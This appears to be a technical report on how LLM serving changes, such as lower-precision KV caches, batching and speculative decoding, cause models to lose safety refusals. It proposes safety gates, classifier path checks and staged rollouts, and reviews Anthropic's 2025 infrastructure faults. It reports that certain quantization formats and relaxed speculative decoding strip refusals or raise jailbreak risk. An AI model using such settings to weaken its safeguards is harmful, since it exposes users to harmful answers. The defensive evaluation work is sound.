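The 8-bit columns matter most for the provider's planned change. On AdvBench, 8 bits looks nearly harmless, and the team describes it as largely preserving refusals. On HarmBench, all eleven models lost some refusals. Mistral's perplexity at 8 bits matched its 16-bit perplexity to two decimal places, so its 8-bit cache would easily have met the log-probability condition that the provider's evaluators wrote for ordinary quality. The 4-bit cache would have failed, because a perplexity ratio of 1.03 means the average log probability fell by about 0.03, three times the limit.

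Some of the 8-bit flips may be noise. Repeated runs with different random seeds gave identical results on a small test set, but the team doesn't report how many refusals flip on AdvBench or HarmBench when a 16-bit stack runs twice in different environments. Its instruction-following test suggests that the environment can matter a great deal. Qwen-2.5-7B passed 69.5 percent of those prompts at 16 bits and 59.9 percent at 8, but it passed 64.0 percent when the team repeated the 16-bit run in another session. The 5.5-point difference between the two 16-bit runs is more than half the apparent 9.6-point effect of the 8-bit cache.

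Labelling errors also matter more at 8 bits. Two people labelled 200 answers without knowing which stack had produced them, and WildGuard's labels matched their final labels on 94 percent of them. Using the human labels changed the flip rates by at most 2 points, which is small compared with 15.2 percent but about as large as most of the 8-bit effects on AdvBench.

Most of these experiments simulated a smaller cache by rounding the values and immediately converting them back. The team also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM with two real 8-bit floating-point formats, on 100 AdvBench prompts. The model refused 99 of them at 16 bits. It answered 30 of those 99 (30.3 percent) with the e5m2 format and 7 (7.1 percent) with e4m3. The simulated 8-bit cache, which used evenly spaced levels, had turned only 0.2 percent of refusals into answers.

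Both real formats use 8 bits, but the first keeps two for a number's digits and the second keeps three, so the first rounds more coarsely. The remaining bits hold the number's sign and scale. With so few prompts the exact rates are uncertain (the 95 percent interval for the second format runs from 3.5 to 13.9 percent), but the difference between the formats is too large to attribute to chance. A change record that lists only "8-bit cache" therefore omits the specific format, which reviewers need to know.

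These figures come from open models, most of them small, and not from commercial services. Closed providers may use other formats, finer scaling or additional safeguards. The study shows that a smaller cache can remove refusals without much warning, but it does not estimate how often this happens in services people use.

### Why refusals might break first

Xu and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. Earlier research had found that refusal depends on a few directions among the thousands of dimensions in a model's internal values. Perplexity reflects all the dimensions together, so damage to those few directions can have little effect on it.

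The damage depends on how the engine rounds. In the simplest scheme, all the channels in a layer (the individual dimensions of the saved keys or values) share one set of evenly spaced levels. If R is the widest range of any channel and b the number of bits, the distance between levels is

step = R / (2ᵇ − 1)

Suppose an unusual channel with a range of 100 shares a scale with a channel that carries information about refusal and has a range of 2. At 4 bits, the step between levels is 100/15, or about 6.7, which is more than three times the refusal channel's range, so nearly all of that channel's information is lost. At 8 bits, the step is 0.39, which leaves the refusal channel five or six usable levels. If it had its own scale, it would have 16 levels even at 4 bits.

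This suggests a remedy, but only for models whose refusal information sits in the narrow channels. If it sits in the wide ones, those channels already set the scale and finer scaling gains little. To tell the cases apart, the team first reduces the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits and looks for the layer that causes the most flips. It then tests that layer with a shared scale and with a separate scale for each channel, and calculates

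per-channel reduction = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales) / (flip rate with a shared scale)

If the value is near 100 percent, finer scaling should help, but if it is low, the operator should keep the sensitive layers at 16 bits. The team also counts how many layers cause flips, because repairing one layer does little when twenty are causing the damage. The procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model, and the final comparison needs as few as 20 prompts.

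For Qwen-2.5-7B, reducing only the first of its 28 layers to 3 bits flipped 69 percent of the refusals on the team's own test set. Keeping the first two layers at 16 bits and the rest at 4 bits cut the AdvBench flip rate from 90.3 to 1.9 percent. Using finer scaling instead, with one factor for every 64 channels, left the rate at 88.2 percent. For Mistral-7B, finer scaling worked better than protecting layers, but it only halved the rate, to 7.3 percent.

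Protecting two of Qwen's layers enlarges the cache by about 21 percent, because each protected layer takes four times as much space as a 4-bit layer. The paper gives the increase as 7 percent, which is the two layers' share of all the layers. Protecting them still adds much less memory than returning the whole cache to 16 bits.

The diagnostic reportedly picked the right direction for all ten models tested in this way, but this is limited evidence of its predictive ability. In the team's test of a more refined quantization method, finer scaling did not increase the number of flips on any of eight models, so a forecast that it would help was very likely to be right. The size of the benefit was harder to predict. DeepSeek-7B had a per-channel reduction of 87.5 percent, yet the refined method recovered only 22 percent of its lost refusals at 2 bits. The diagnostic is useful for deciding which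 repair to try first, but evaluators still have to measure the result.

### Batching causes far fewer flips

A change in batching alters only the order of some additions, not the number format, so it should affect refusals much less than changing the format would. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this by sending the same prompts to the same models in batches of different sizes, using greedy decoding.

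The first experiment, on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, initially overstated how often safety behaviour changed. Labels changed on 0.51 percent of safety prompts and 0.14 percent of ordinary questions. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes in behaviour and judged only 17 to be real. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words and the automated scorer had missed one of the refusals. The corrected rate was about 0.16 percent.

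The apparent danger to safety also disappeared in a larger experiment with 15 models. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as labels for ordinary questions. The safety flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39 percent across models, and 159 flips went from answering to refusing, while 81 went the other way. These figures come from automated scoring, so they probably include many false flips like those in the first experiment.

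Models whose wording changed most under batching also had the most safety flips, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation is inevitable, because a safety label can't change unless the text does. Providers can still use it, because comparing text takes little effort and shows which models need a closer look.

A third experiment tested whether a request's neighbours in the batch affect refusals. It found no overall effect, but it could reliably detect only differences of 4.7 points or more, and it confirmed batch sharing in only 22 percent of cases. Of the 31 flips it recorded, 28 went from refusing to answering. This is the opposite of the tendency among the 15 models, but 31 flips are too few to establish which direction is typical.

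To find the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed earlier. With standard vLLM, 22 of the labels changed. With batch-invariant kernels, no labels or text changed. The comparison shows that the standard kernels caused the label changes on this hardware and version of vLLM. The rate of 22 in 55 doesn't represent prompts in general, because these were already known to be unstable.

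The corrected rate is based on one person's judgement of 63 answers from three small models, and the paper was accepted for a workshop rather than a main conference. It provides little evidence about large models spread over many chips. Its most widely applicable result may be that nearly three-quarters of the flips an automated scorer found were false positives.

### How the two findings compare

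| | Xu and colleagues | Kadadekar |
|---|---|---|
| Serving change | Fewer bits in the KV cache | Different batch sizes |
| Models | 11, from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters | 3 small ones at first, then 15 |
| Typical result | 0 to 10% of refusals flip at 8 bits, and up to 90% at 4 | About 0.16% of safety labels change after correction |
| Human check | Two people, 200 answers | One person, 63 candidate flips |
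| Remedy tested | Finer scaling, or some layers at 16 bits | Batch-invariant kernels |

The two rates have different denominators (original refusals for one, all safety prompts for the other), so dividing one by the other would be misleading, but the order of magnitude is clear enough. Kadadekar also advises operators to test quantization before batching, because quantization had much larger effects in related experiments.

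*AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) supports the general concern but does not repeat either experiment. It reports that a different kind of cache compression, which discards tokens instead of rounding their cached values, made Llama-3.1-8B more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a small draft model could weaken the refusals of the large model that checks its proposals. Even a draft model trained to prefer harmful answers made no detectable difference. But the study treated differences of up to 3 points as equivalent, almost 20 times the corrected batching rate, and it comes from the same researcher as the batching paper. By contrast, *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) examined relaxed versions, in which the large model checks less strictly to save time.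 Jailbreak risk grew much faster than usefulness fell, mainly because of what the draft model wrote at the start of an answer. Reviewers should ask whether a speculative method is exact or relaxed before they rely on either result.

The evidence on quantized weights is mixed, partly because of how researchers measure refusal. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. With 4-bit weights, a corrected keyword detector recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals, but after calibration against human labels, harmful compliance had risen by only 2.6 points. With 8-bit weights, only one model changed significantly, and it refused more often. The paper also cites a study of a compressed KV cache in which refusals fell according to a keyword detector but not a classifier.

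They explain how a detector can invent an effect. Let π be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals the detector finds and c the share of other answers it correctly leaves alone. The measured rate is

m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

If a model refuses 90 percent of requests on both stacks, and the detector finds 95 percent of refusals on the old stack but 90 percent on the new one, the measured refusal rate falls by 4.5 points although the actual rate is the same. This can happen when the new stack makes the model phrase its refusals differently. One model family in the study wrote refusals with a curly apostrophe, and the original keyword list contained only straight ones.

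### How many prompts are enough?

With a true flip rate p and n independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one flip is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance at the corrected batching rate of 0.16 percent, evaluators need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0016) ≈ 1,870

A test of 500 prompts would have only a 55 percent chance of finding even one that flips from refused to answered. If it found none, the true flip rate would be below about 0.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. For a service that refuses 50,000 harmful requests a day, that still allows up to 300 newly answered ones.

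Only requests that the reference refuses count towards the sample size, n, for a conditional flip rate. If the reference refuses 63 percent of the test set, as Mistral-7B did on AdvBench, evaluators need almost 3,000 prompts to get 1,870 refusals. The prompts must also be different requests, because twenty rewordings of one question about explosives give much less information than twenty separate questions.

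As in the equivalence tests, evaluators also have to compare the old stack with itself, because ordinary batching can flip refusals even when nothing has changed. By the paired formula used for accuracy tests, detecting a rise in the flip rate from a background of 0.16 percent to 0.32 percent would take about 14,700 refusals. Few providers have that many distinct harmful prompts.

Evaluators can learn more from a smaller test set by adding requests that the model refuses only some of the time. Responses to these borderline requests flip easily between refusal and compliance, so they reveal a shift sooner. Evaluators should report these results separately, because the flip rate on borderline requests does not show how the model handles ordinary harmful requests.

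### Checking the classifiers on every route

Evaluators should test the model with the safeguard classifiers switched off, even though a refusal flip reaches the user only if the classifiers also let the answer through. If the classifiers catch nine harmful answers in ten, a test of the whole service will show only a tenth of the model's refusal flips, and the provider will have lost one layer of protection without noticing.

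The classifiers need their own tests, which should first check that the stack calls them on every path a request can take. A request may take an unusual path because its region is overloaded, a chip has failed or the usual model is unavailable. Engineers often build these fallbacks in a hurry and rarely use them, so a missing classifier is easy to overlook. A new cache format may also create another path if the provider keeps some servers at 16 bits for very long conversations.

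The provider can use the inventory to list every combination of product, region, hardware pool and fallback. It can then set the classifiers to block a harmless test phrase and send that phrase down each path, once in a request and once in an answer. With three products, four regions, two pools and one fallback for each, there are 48 paths and 96 tests, which a script can run every day. Engineers also need to disable a classifier in a test environment to see how the stack responds, because some stacks withhold the answer when a classifier doesn't respond in time and others send it unchecked.

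Test phrases cover only the paths that somebody has listed. To find the others, the provider can compare the number of answers it delivers with the number of classifier verdicts it logs. If it delivers 10 million answers in a day and logs 9.99 million verdicts, 10,000 answers went out unchecked, and the records of those answers should show which path they took.

The thresholds need checking as well. Suppose a classifier blocks answers that score above 0.80, a value engineers chose because it caught 95 percent of harmful answers in a test. If a serving change lowers the scores slightly, the same threshold may catch 91 percent. This can happen because the classifier's own stack has changed, or because the main model now writes answers the classifier handles less well. Abbas and colleagues studied detectors used for evaluation, so their results are only indirect evidence about live classifiers,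 but the arithmetic of a changing error rate is the same. Evaluators therefore need fresh answers from the new stack, labelled by people, as well as the old test set.

### A safety gate for the 8-bit cache

Before the first run, the provider's evaluators and safety staff write down the following conditions. As with the rule for ordinary quality, the numbers are illustrative.

1. The cache has already passed the tests of ordinary quality. The reference is the 16-bit stack on which the original safety evaluations ran, and both stacks use production settings. The classifiers are off until condition 6.
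2. The test set contains 4,000 different harmful requests that the reference refuses. They cover each type of harm in the company's policy and its main languages, and 1,000 of them come late in conversations of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The reference runs a second time and the 8-bit stack once. People who don't know which stack wrote an answer read every candidate flip. The upper confidence limit for the additional flips must be below 0.5 percentage points overall and below 1 point for the long conversations.
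3. If a request in the most dangerous categories flips, evaluators run it 20 more times on each stack. The release stops if the 8-bit stack answers it repeatedly and the 16-bit stack never does.
4. On 2,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the upper confidence limit for the rise in refusals is below 1 point.
5. Deception, privacy, saved jailbreaks and conversations with users in distress each pass a separate test with its own limit.
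6. With the classifiers on, every path blocks the test phrase. At the existing thresholds, detection and false alarms stay within tolerance on answers from the new stack.
7. As in the quality tests, a missing result counts as a failure.

The second condition uses the same formula as the accuracy test. Suppose the 8-bit stack alone answers 14 of the requests and the second reference run alone answers 6. The additional flip rate is 8/4,000, or 0.20 points, and the upper limit is

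0.20 + 1.645 × √20 / 4,000 × 100 ≈ 0.38 points

so the cache passes. A model that behaved as Mistral-7B did on AdvBench at 8 bits would have about 110 flips and would clearly fail.

The limit is strict. On HarmBench, ten of the eleven open models lost more than 0.5 percent of their refusals at 8 bits, though without a second reference run it's unclear how much of that was noise. A provider might accept a looser limit for minor harms, but the head of safety should have to agree to it before the tests run.

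The test includes long conversations because the published evidence covers only shorter ones. Xu and colleagues put up to 8,192 tokens of harmless text before the harmful requests and found no consistent worsening, but they did this with only two models at 4 bits. The provider wants the smaller cache mainly for conversations more than ten times that length.

The fourth condition guards against a failure that would look like an improvement on a refusal test alone. A damaged model can become both less helpful and less safe. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85 percent of harmless prompts, up from 2 percent, and answered more than half of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused.

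If the cache fails on refusals, the engineers can try finer scaling or look for sensitive layers. At 8 bits there may be too few flips to locate those layers, so the engineers would scan at 3 bits and confirm the repair at 8. Keeping two of the model's 80 layers at 16 bits would add about 0.4 gigabytes to the 16 gigabytes that a 100,000-token conversation needs. The repaired cache then goes through the whole gate again with harmful requests that the engineers haven't seen, because a repair tuned on the original 4,000 requests could pass on those and fail on others.

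## Releasing in stages, monitoring and rolling back

If the 8-bit cache passes its quality and safety tests, evaluators will have tried it on about 14,000 requests they chose, while the provider answers ten million a day. Real traffic includes loads, pauses, languages and conversation lengths that no test set contains. A staged release first sends a small share of users' requests to the changed stack, so a fault that the tests missed harms fewer people.

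### The release sequence

Companies publish few details of how they stage changes to their serving infrastructure. Anthropic mentions spot checks and small "canary" groups, and Alibaba's engineers start with a limited rollout. The five steps below are recommended practice, and no provider is known to follow them exactly.

The sequence starts with shadow traffic. The provider copies some real requests to the changed stack and discards its answers, so users see only the old stack's answers. Engineers can measure speed and memory under realistic load and compare the log probabilities that the two stacks give to the same text. They can't see how a conversation would develop on the changed stack, because the user's next message responds to the old stack's answer. They also have to block tool calls from the copied requests, or a customer might receive the same order twice.

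In a canary release, a small share of users get their answers from the changed stack, while a control group of the same size stays on the old one. The provider should keep each user on one stack, because engineers can learn little about either from a conversation that moves between them. Engineers should restart both groups' servers at the same time, since a newly restarted server can behave differently from one that has run for weeks.

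A soak period is a fixed time during which a change stays at limited scale, even if the measurements look good. For example, a 40-minute canary could not have caught the Claude Code fault that began only after an hour of idle time. A week is a sensible minimum because weekday and weekend users ask for different things.

The provider then raises the share in steps. Batches get fuller and routes busier with each step, so engineers repeat the comparison every time. Finally, they remove the old code and the capacity reserved for it. Doing this too early makes it impossible to roll back, but if they never do it, they keep code that nobody tests any more.

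| Step | Main measurements | Stop when | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow traffic | Log probabilities, speed, memory, errors | A difference exceeds the tolerance from the equivalence tests | Inference engineer, evaluator |
| Canary release | Complaints, abnormal answers, classifier blocks, compared with the control group | An answer goes out unchecked, or a measure passes its limit | On-call engineer, evaluator, safety staff |
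| Soak period | The same, plus memory leaks and long or interrupted sessions | A measure gets steadily worse, even within its limit | The same people |
| Wider rollout | The same, for each hardware pool and route | One pool or route departs from the others | The same people, and the product manager |
| Removal of the old path | Whether anything still uses it, and whether answers change without it | Any request still depends on it | Site reliability engineer, evaluator |

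Anyone listed in the last column should be able to stop the release on their own, without first proving that the change caused the problem. Resuming it should require approval from the risk owner and, if the alarm concerned safety, from the head of safety too.

Evaluators have to allow for repeated checks when they set the limits. If they check the accumulating results five times, each time with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. They can set a stricter limit for each check or accept some unnecessary pauses.

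### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made the answers of Anthropic's Claude models worse.

The earliest was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. It initially affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted, and some of them got a series of worse answers because the routing was sticky. The error was rarer on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 percent of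 requests on Google's Vertex AI.

Anthropic deployed a routing fix on 4 September. The rollout was complete on its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September. The company doesn't explain why servers set up for long inputs answered short ones badly.

On 25 August, Anthropic also deployed a misconfiguration to its TPU servers. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly fitted the context. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when the company rolled the change back.

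An early public notice seems to concern the same fault. A copy on the outage-tracking site IsDown, *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), dates it 29 August. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 4.1's quality was degraded from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August, or 56.5 hours. The company blamed a rollout of its inference stack, which it had rolled back for Opus 4.1 and was still rolling back for Opus 4. If this was the TPU misconfiguration, as the dates and models suggest, the fault continued in Sonnet 4 for five days after it was removed from Opus 4.1. When engineers roll back a component for one model, they should immediately check every other model that the inventory links to it.

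The remaining fault began with a workaround that Anthropic's engineers added in December 2024, after they found that their TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They later traced the problem to mixed precision. Some operations ran in 16 bits and others in 32, so different parts of the calculation gave different results for which token ranked highest. In late August 2025 they deployed rewritten sampling code that corrected the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because they believed they no longer needed it.

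The workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most probable tokens quickly by tolerating errors among the least probable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. The outcome also depended on which operations ran before or after top-k and on whether debugging tools were on. The engineers' test case for the fault gave correct results on ordinary processors.

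Anthropic confirmed this fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back that model's code on 4 September. It rolled back Opus 3's code on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the fault. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back that model too, as a precaution. It then switched to exact top-k and moved some more operations to 32-bit precision, which slightly reduced efficiency. This repair was itself a serving change, and Anthropic warned that it could slightly alter which tokens fall within the top-p threshold, so a few customers might want to adjust their settings.

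The postmortem gives two dates for the sampling deployment, 25 August in its summary of the fault and 26 August in its technical account. 26 August is more likely, because the post's timeline attributes the two later faults to deployments on 25 and 26 August, and the one on the 25th was the misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident notice from the time, lists a fault affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September.

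Engineers could have made the top-k fault easier to find by first releasing the new sampling code with the workaround still in place, then removing the workaround a week later. Any errors that first appeared after the removal would have pointed to it as the cause.

### Why a canary can pass a real fault

A provider with a canary group can still miss a fault as large as the routing error of early August. Suppose users complain about 1 percent of normal answers and 5 percent of faulty ones. (These rates are assumptions, since Anthropic hasn't published its own.) If 0.8 percent of the canary's answers are faulty, its complaint rate is

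0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 5% = 1.032%

The control group's rate is 1 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01032 × 0.98968) / 0.00032² ≈ 1.5 million requests

| Requests in the comparison | Share that are faulty | Complaint rate | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, as in early August | 0.8% | 1.032% | about 1.5 million |
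| All, as in the worst hour | 16% | 1.64% | about 5,000 |
| Only those on the faulty route | 100% | 5% | about 280 |

A provider that receives ten million requests a day and sends 1 percent of them to the canary would need 15 days to collect 1.5 million. If the error affected 16 percent of requests, the canary would collect enough to detect it in little more than an hour. A two-day canary would therefore probably have missed the routing error at its 5 August rate, which the load-balancing change later increased twentyfold.

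Real complaints are probably scarcer than the example assumes. If both complaint rates were a tenth as high, the provider would need about 15 million requests in each group. Several messages from one annoyed user are also weaker evidence than the same number from different users, especially with sticky routing. Some customers also have nobody watching the output. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that in automated pipelines a drop in quality may stay hidden until several tasks later.

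More traffic doesn't help if the canary's conditions differ from normal service. Approximate top-k failed only at certain batch sizes, which a lightly loaded canary server may never reach. The control group can also be faulty. In late August, engineers testing a change on Sonnet 4 would have compared it with a stack that already misrouted some requests and corrupted others, so an additional fault would have been harder to see.

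Employees are not a reliable canary group either. At first, Anthropic couldn't reproduce the lost reasoning in Claude Code, partly because of two unrelated experiments. One, on message queuing, ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking and suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public versions.

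### Watching each server and route

Engineers can find some faults without waiting for complaints or testing for statistical significance. For example, a short request should never reach a server reserved for long ones, so a program can count the exceptions. If 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted, there would be a 99.97 percent chance of at least one exception in the first 1,000. An automatic count could have revealed the routing error within minutes if someone had written down where short requests were supposed to go.

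To find faults that break no such rule, the provider has to measure the quality of the model's answers. Anthropic ran regular evaluations in August 2025, and afterwards promised to run them continuously on its actual production systems, which it expected would catch problems like the routing error. A program can run such evaluations by sending questions with known answers through the same entry point as users' requests, at every hour and level of load.

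How soon continuous evaluation would detect misrouting depends on how the provider groups the results. Suppose misrouting halves accuracy on the affected requests from 70 percent. By the paired formula for benchmark tests, detecting it takes about 250 questions when 16 percent of requests are misrouted (assuming 10 percent disagreement between runs) and about 50,000 when 0.8 percent are (assuming 5 percent disagreement). Continuous evaluation would therefore probably have raised an alarm at the end of August but not at the beginning.

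The provider can detect a fault with far fewer requests if it records the model, chip type, server pool, route and software version for every answer and compares the groups. In the complaint example, this reduces the sample needed from 1.5 million requests to about 280 on the faulty route. The canary would have to handle about 35,000 requests to collect those 280, which takes hours instead of weeks. Evaluators also need to send test questions directly to each pool, because few questions sent through the normal entrance will reach a rarely used route.

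Splitting the results creates more chances for a false alarm. With 20 groups and a 5 percent risk in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Evaluators can lower the risk to 0.25 percent per group, which raises the required sample from 280 to about 540. The larger sample is worthwhile because the split results help evaluators identify which servers to examine.

Critics questioned whether evaluations were the right remedy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, who noticed an "apparent absence of unit tests" (automated checks of single pieces of code) and thought Anthropic was simply relying more on evaluations. A postmortem needn't list every test a company runs, so Anthropic may have had unit tests it didn't mention. But he is right that a direct check is better where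 one exists. Engineers could compare approximate with exact top-k on real TPUs at every batch size in use and get a clear answer within minutes. They would also have to run this comparison inside the full model, since the fault changed with the surrounding operations.

### What engineers may read

When users complain about bad answers, engineers want to read them. Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit how and when they can, particularly if the user hasn't submitted the conversation as feedback. The company says this is one reason its engineers struggled to identify and reproduce the faults. The controls protect users, whose conversations can include medical questions, private quarrels and employers' code.

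Wider access would have helped with some of the faults more than others. Anyone who saw Thai characters in an English answer would have known something was broken, but a misrouted answer might have looked merely mediocre. An engineer who read a bad answer caused by approximate top-k and repeated the prompt might well have received a good one. To explain such a failure, the engineer needs to know which server produced the answer, what software it was running and the batch size, none of which requires reading the text.

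A provider can therefore keep a short technical record of every answer and delete the text under its normal rules. If a user later reports an answer, engineers can look up its record. Programs on the server can also count warning signs, such as answers with characters from a script the prompt doesn't use or code that won't parse, and save only the totals. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Even totals can reveal something about a customer who is alone on a server pool, so the provider should merge very small groups.

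Engineers will still need to read prompts and responses to diagnose some faults. They can ask the affected user for permission, or write artificial prompts based on the complaint. If neither is possible, someone outside the team could approve access to a few conversations for a limited time, and internal auditors could check the access log. Each of these options takes longer than looking up conversations in a database, so a provider with strict privacy rules needs better automatic measurements than one whose staff can read everything.

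### Did Anthropic keep its promises?

Besides continuous evaluation, Anthropic promised in September 2025 to develop more sensitive evaluations and tools for investigating users' feedback without sacrificing privacy. It said it had already built some evaluations that could more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It has not published the results of these evaluations, so outsiders have to judge them by later incidents.

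Two months later, a small fraction of Haiku 4.5's outputs were worse from 3 p.m. Pacific time on 3 November, according to a notice from the company in IsDown's *Degraded outputs quality from Haiku 4.5* (2025). Engineers deployed a fix at 10:45 the next morning, just under 20 hours later, compared with 56.5 hours for Opus 4.1 in August and a month for the routing error. The notice doesn't mention how the company discovered the problem. Continuous evaluation may have caught it, or the fault may have been more obvious.

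The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 provide more evidence, but it is mixed. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its programming interface and inference layer were unaffected. It could hardly have done that in August 2025, so its monitoring of the inference layer may well have improved, though it published no measurements. But neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the product-layer faults at first. The lower reasoning effort remained the default for 34 days, the fault that discarded reasoning lasted 15 days, and the instruction to write less lasted four.

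In both accounts, detection was late partly because the company found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation and its evaluations missed the problem. In 2026 it took more than a week to trace the reasoning fault, and it found the damage from the prompt only when it removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. Its 2025 promises concerned infrastructure, so it didn't strictly break them, but it hadn't applied the lessons to the product layer.

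Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code. It has also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that could reduce intelligence, which suggests that at least some such changes previously went out without them.

### Rolling back before anyone knows the cause

Engineers who see a warning can undo the latest change at once or leave it in place while they look for the cause. Waiting has some advantages. The warning may be false, and a rollback can interrupt users, restore an older fault, or destroy the conditions engineers need to reproduce the problem. If they have released five changes since the last good measurement, they may not know which one to undo.

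For most serving changes, the cost of waiting is still higher. The 8-bit cache saves the provider about $12,000 a day. Suppose evaluators see only a 10 percent chance that it is spoiling 0.8 percent of the day's ten million answers. The expected harm is then 8,000 spoiled answers a day, and a rollback costs $1.50 for each one it prevents. A provider might reasonably keep the cache if the suspected harm were clumsy phrasing, but that would be hard to justify if it were wrong medical advice.

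Rolling back can also help when the latest change isn't the cause. If Anthropic had reversed its load-balancing change on 29 August, when complaints spiked, the share of misrouted requests would probably have fallen back towards 0.8 percent. But once the complaints stop, everyone may assume the problem is solved. Engineers should keep the investigation open until they can explain why the rollback worked. They should also keep one server with the suspect version, cut off from users, so they can still study the fault.

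Anthropic rolled back Sonnet 4's sampling code without having reproduced the fault, which it could do easily because the old code still worked. But undoing a security patch would reopen the vulnerability, so engineers may do better to limit the affected feature while they investigate.

After a rollback, the provider has to check that it worked everywhere. InfoQ reports that after Anthropic announced it had removed the instructions telling Claude Code to be brief, a Reddit user still found them in the system prompt. This is one user's account, and the user may have seen other, similar instructions. The provider can settle such questions with the hourly comparison with the approved record.

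### A rollout and rollback plan for the 8-bit cache

The provider can release the cache in the following stages. The shares and times are illustrative, and the estimates of what each stage can detect assume the same complaint rates as before.

1. **Preparation.** Engineers label every stored cache with its number format, so that a 16-bit server can't reuse an 8-bit cache from an earlier request. Otherwise the control group would receive some of the changed values, and any difference between the groups would shrink. They also keep the 250 accelerators that the change will eventually free.

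2. **Shadow traffic, three days.** The 8-bit stack receives copies of 0.5 percent of requests. It processes the old stack's answers one token at a time, because some engines use the unrounded values while they read a prompt and would hide the loss of precision. The release stops if the average log probability falls by more than 0.01 in any range of conversation lengths.

3. **Canary release, seven days.** One percent of users move to the 8-bit cache, and another 1 percent form the control group. Each group receives about 700,000 answers, enough to detect a fault that affects about 1.2 percent of them. The canary servers hold twice as many conversations as the control servers, as they will after full release, so that they reach the same batch sizes. On the second day, engineers rehearse a rollback and time it.

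4. **Soak period, seven more days.** The canary and control groups each grow to 5 percent of users, which lowers the smallest detectable fault to about 0.5 percent of answers. Evaluators examine conversations of around 100,000 tokens separately, along with sessions that resume after a long pause. Safety staff compare how often the classifiers block answers in the two groups, because a model that refuses less will give the classifiers more to block.

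5. **Wider rollout, six days.** The share rises to 20, 50 and then 99 percent, with two days at each level. One percent of users stay on 16 bits for comparison. Engineers make no other change to routing or batching on these servers unless it is urgent.

6. **Old path, 28 days later.** The risk owner decides whether to release the spare accelerators and move the last 1 percent of users. Engineers keep the 16-bit code, because the safeguard classifiers still use it.

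The release rolls back automatically at any stage if an answer reaches a user without a classifier verdict or a server reads a cache in the wrong format. If complaints, abnormal answers or classifier blocks exceed their limits, the on-call engineer stops expanding the release and has four hours to find a cause outside the cache. If the engineer finds none, the cache goes back to 16 bits. Safety staff can order the rollback immediately if they suspect the model is failing to refuse requests it should refuse.

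Engineers can roll back at two speeds. For a mild fault, new conversations start with a 16-bit cache and open ones finish with their 8-bit cache. For a serious fault, the engine discards every 8-bit cache at once and recomputes the caches at 16 bits from the text of the open conversations. Users then wait longer for their next answer, and the service needs the spare accelerators immediately. Bad answers already given stay in the conversation, and the model reads them again at the next turn, so the provider needs to tell affected users to start a new conversation.

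Keeping 250 accelerators in reserve for the 28 days after full release costs about 336,000 dollars, or 8 percent of the first year's saving. The reserve lets the provider return to 16 bits without shortening conversations or turning users away. If the inference team used the accelerators sooner, as it may want to, the people on duty would hesitate to roll back on suspicion alone.

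## Investigating complaints and repairing the review process

Some faults get through a staged release, and users may notice them before the provider's monitoring detects them. In April 2026, Anthropic said users had made its repairs to Claude Code possible by sending reports from inside the program or posting specific, reproducible examples. But users also complain when nothing is broken, so a provider has to work out whether a fault caused a rise in complaints.

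### Has the model changed, or have its users?

If traffic grows by 30 percent in a month, complaints will probably grow by about as much, so a provider should count them per 10,000 sessions. Even that rate may rise because people bring harder tasks or come to expect more.

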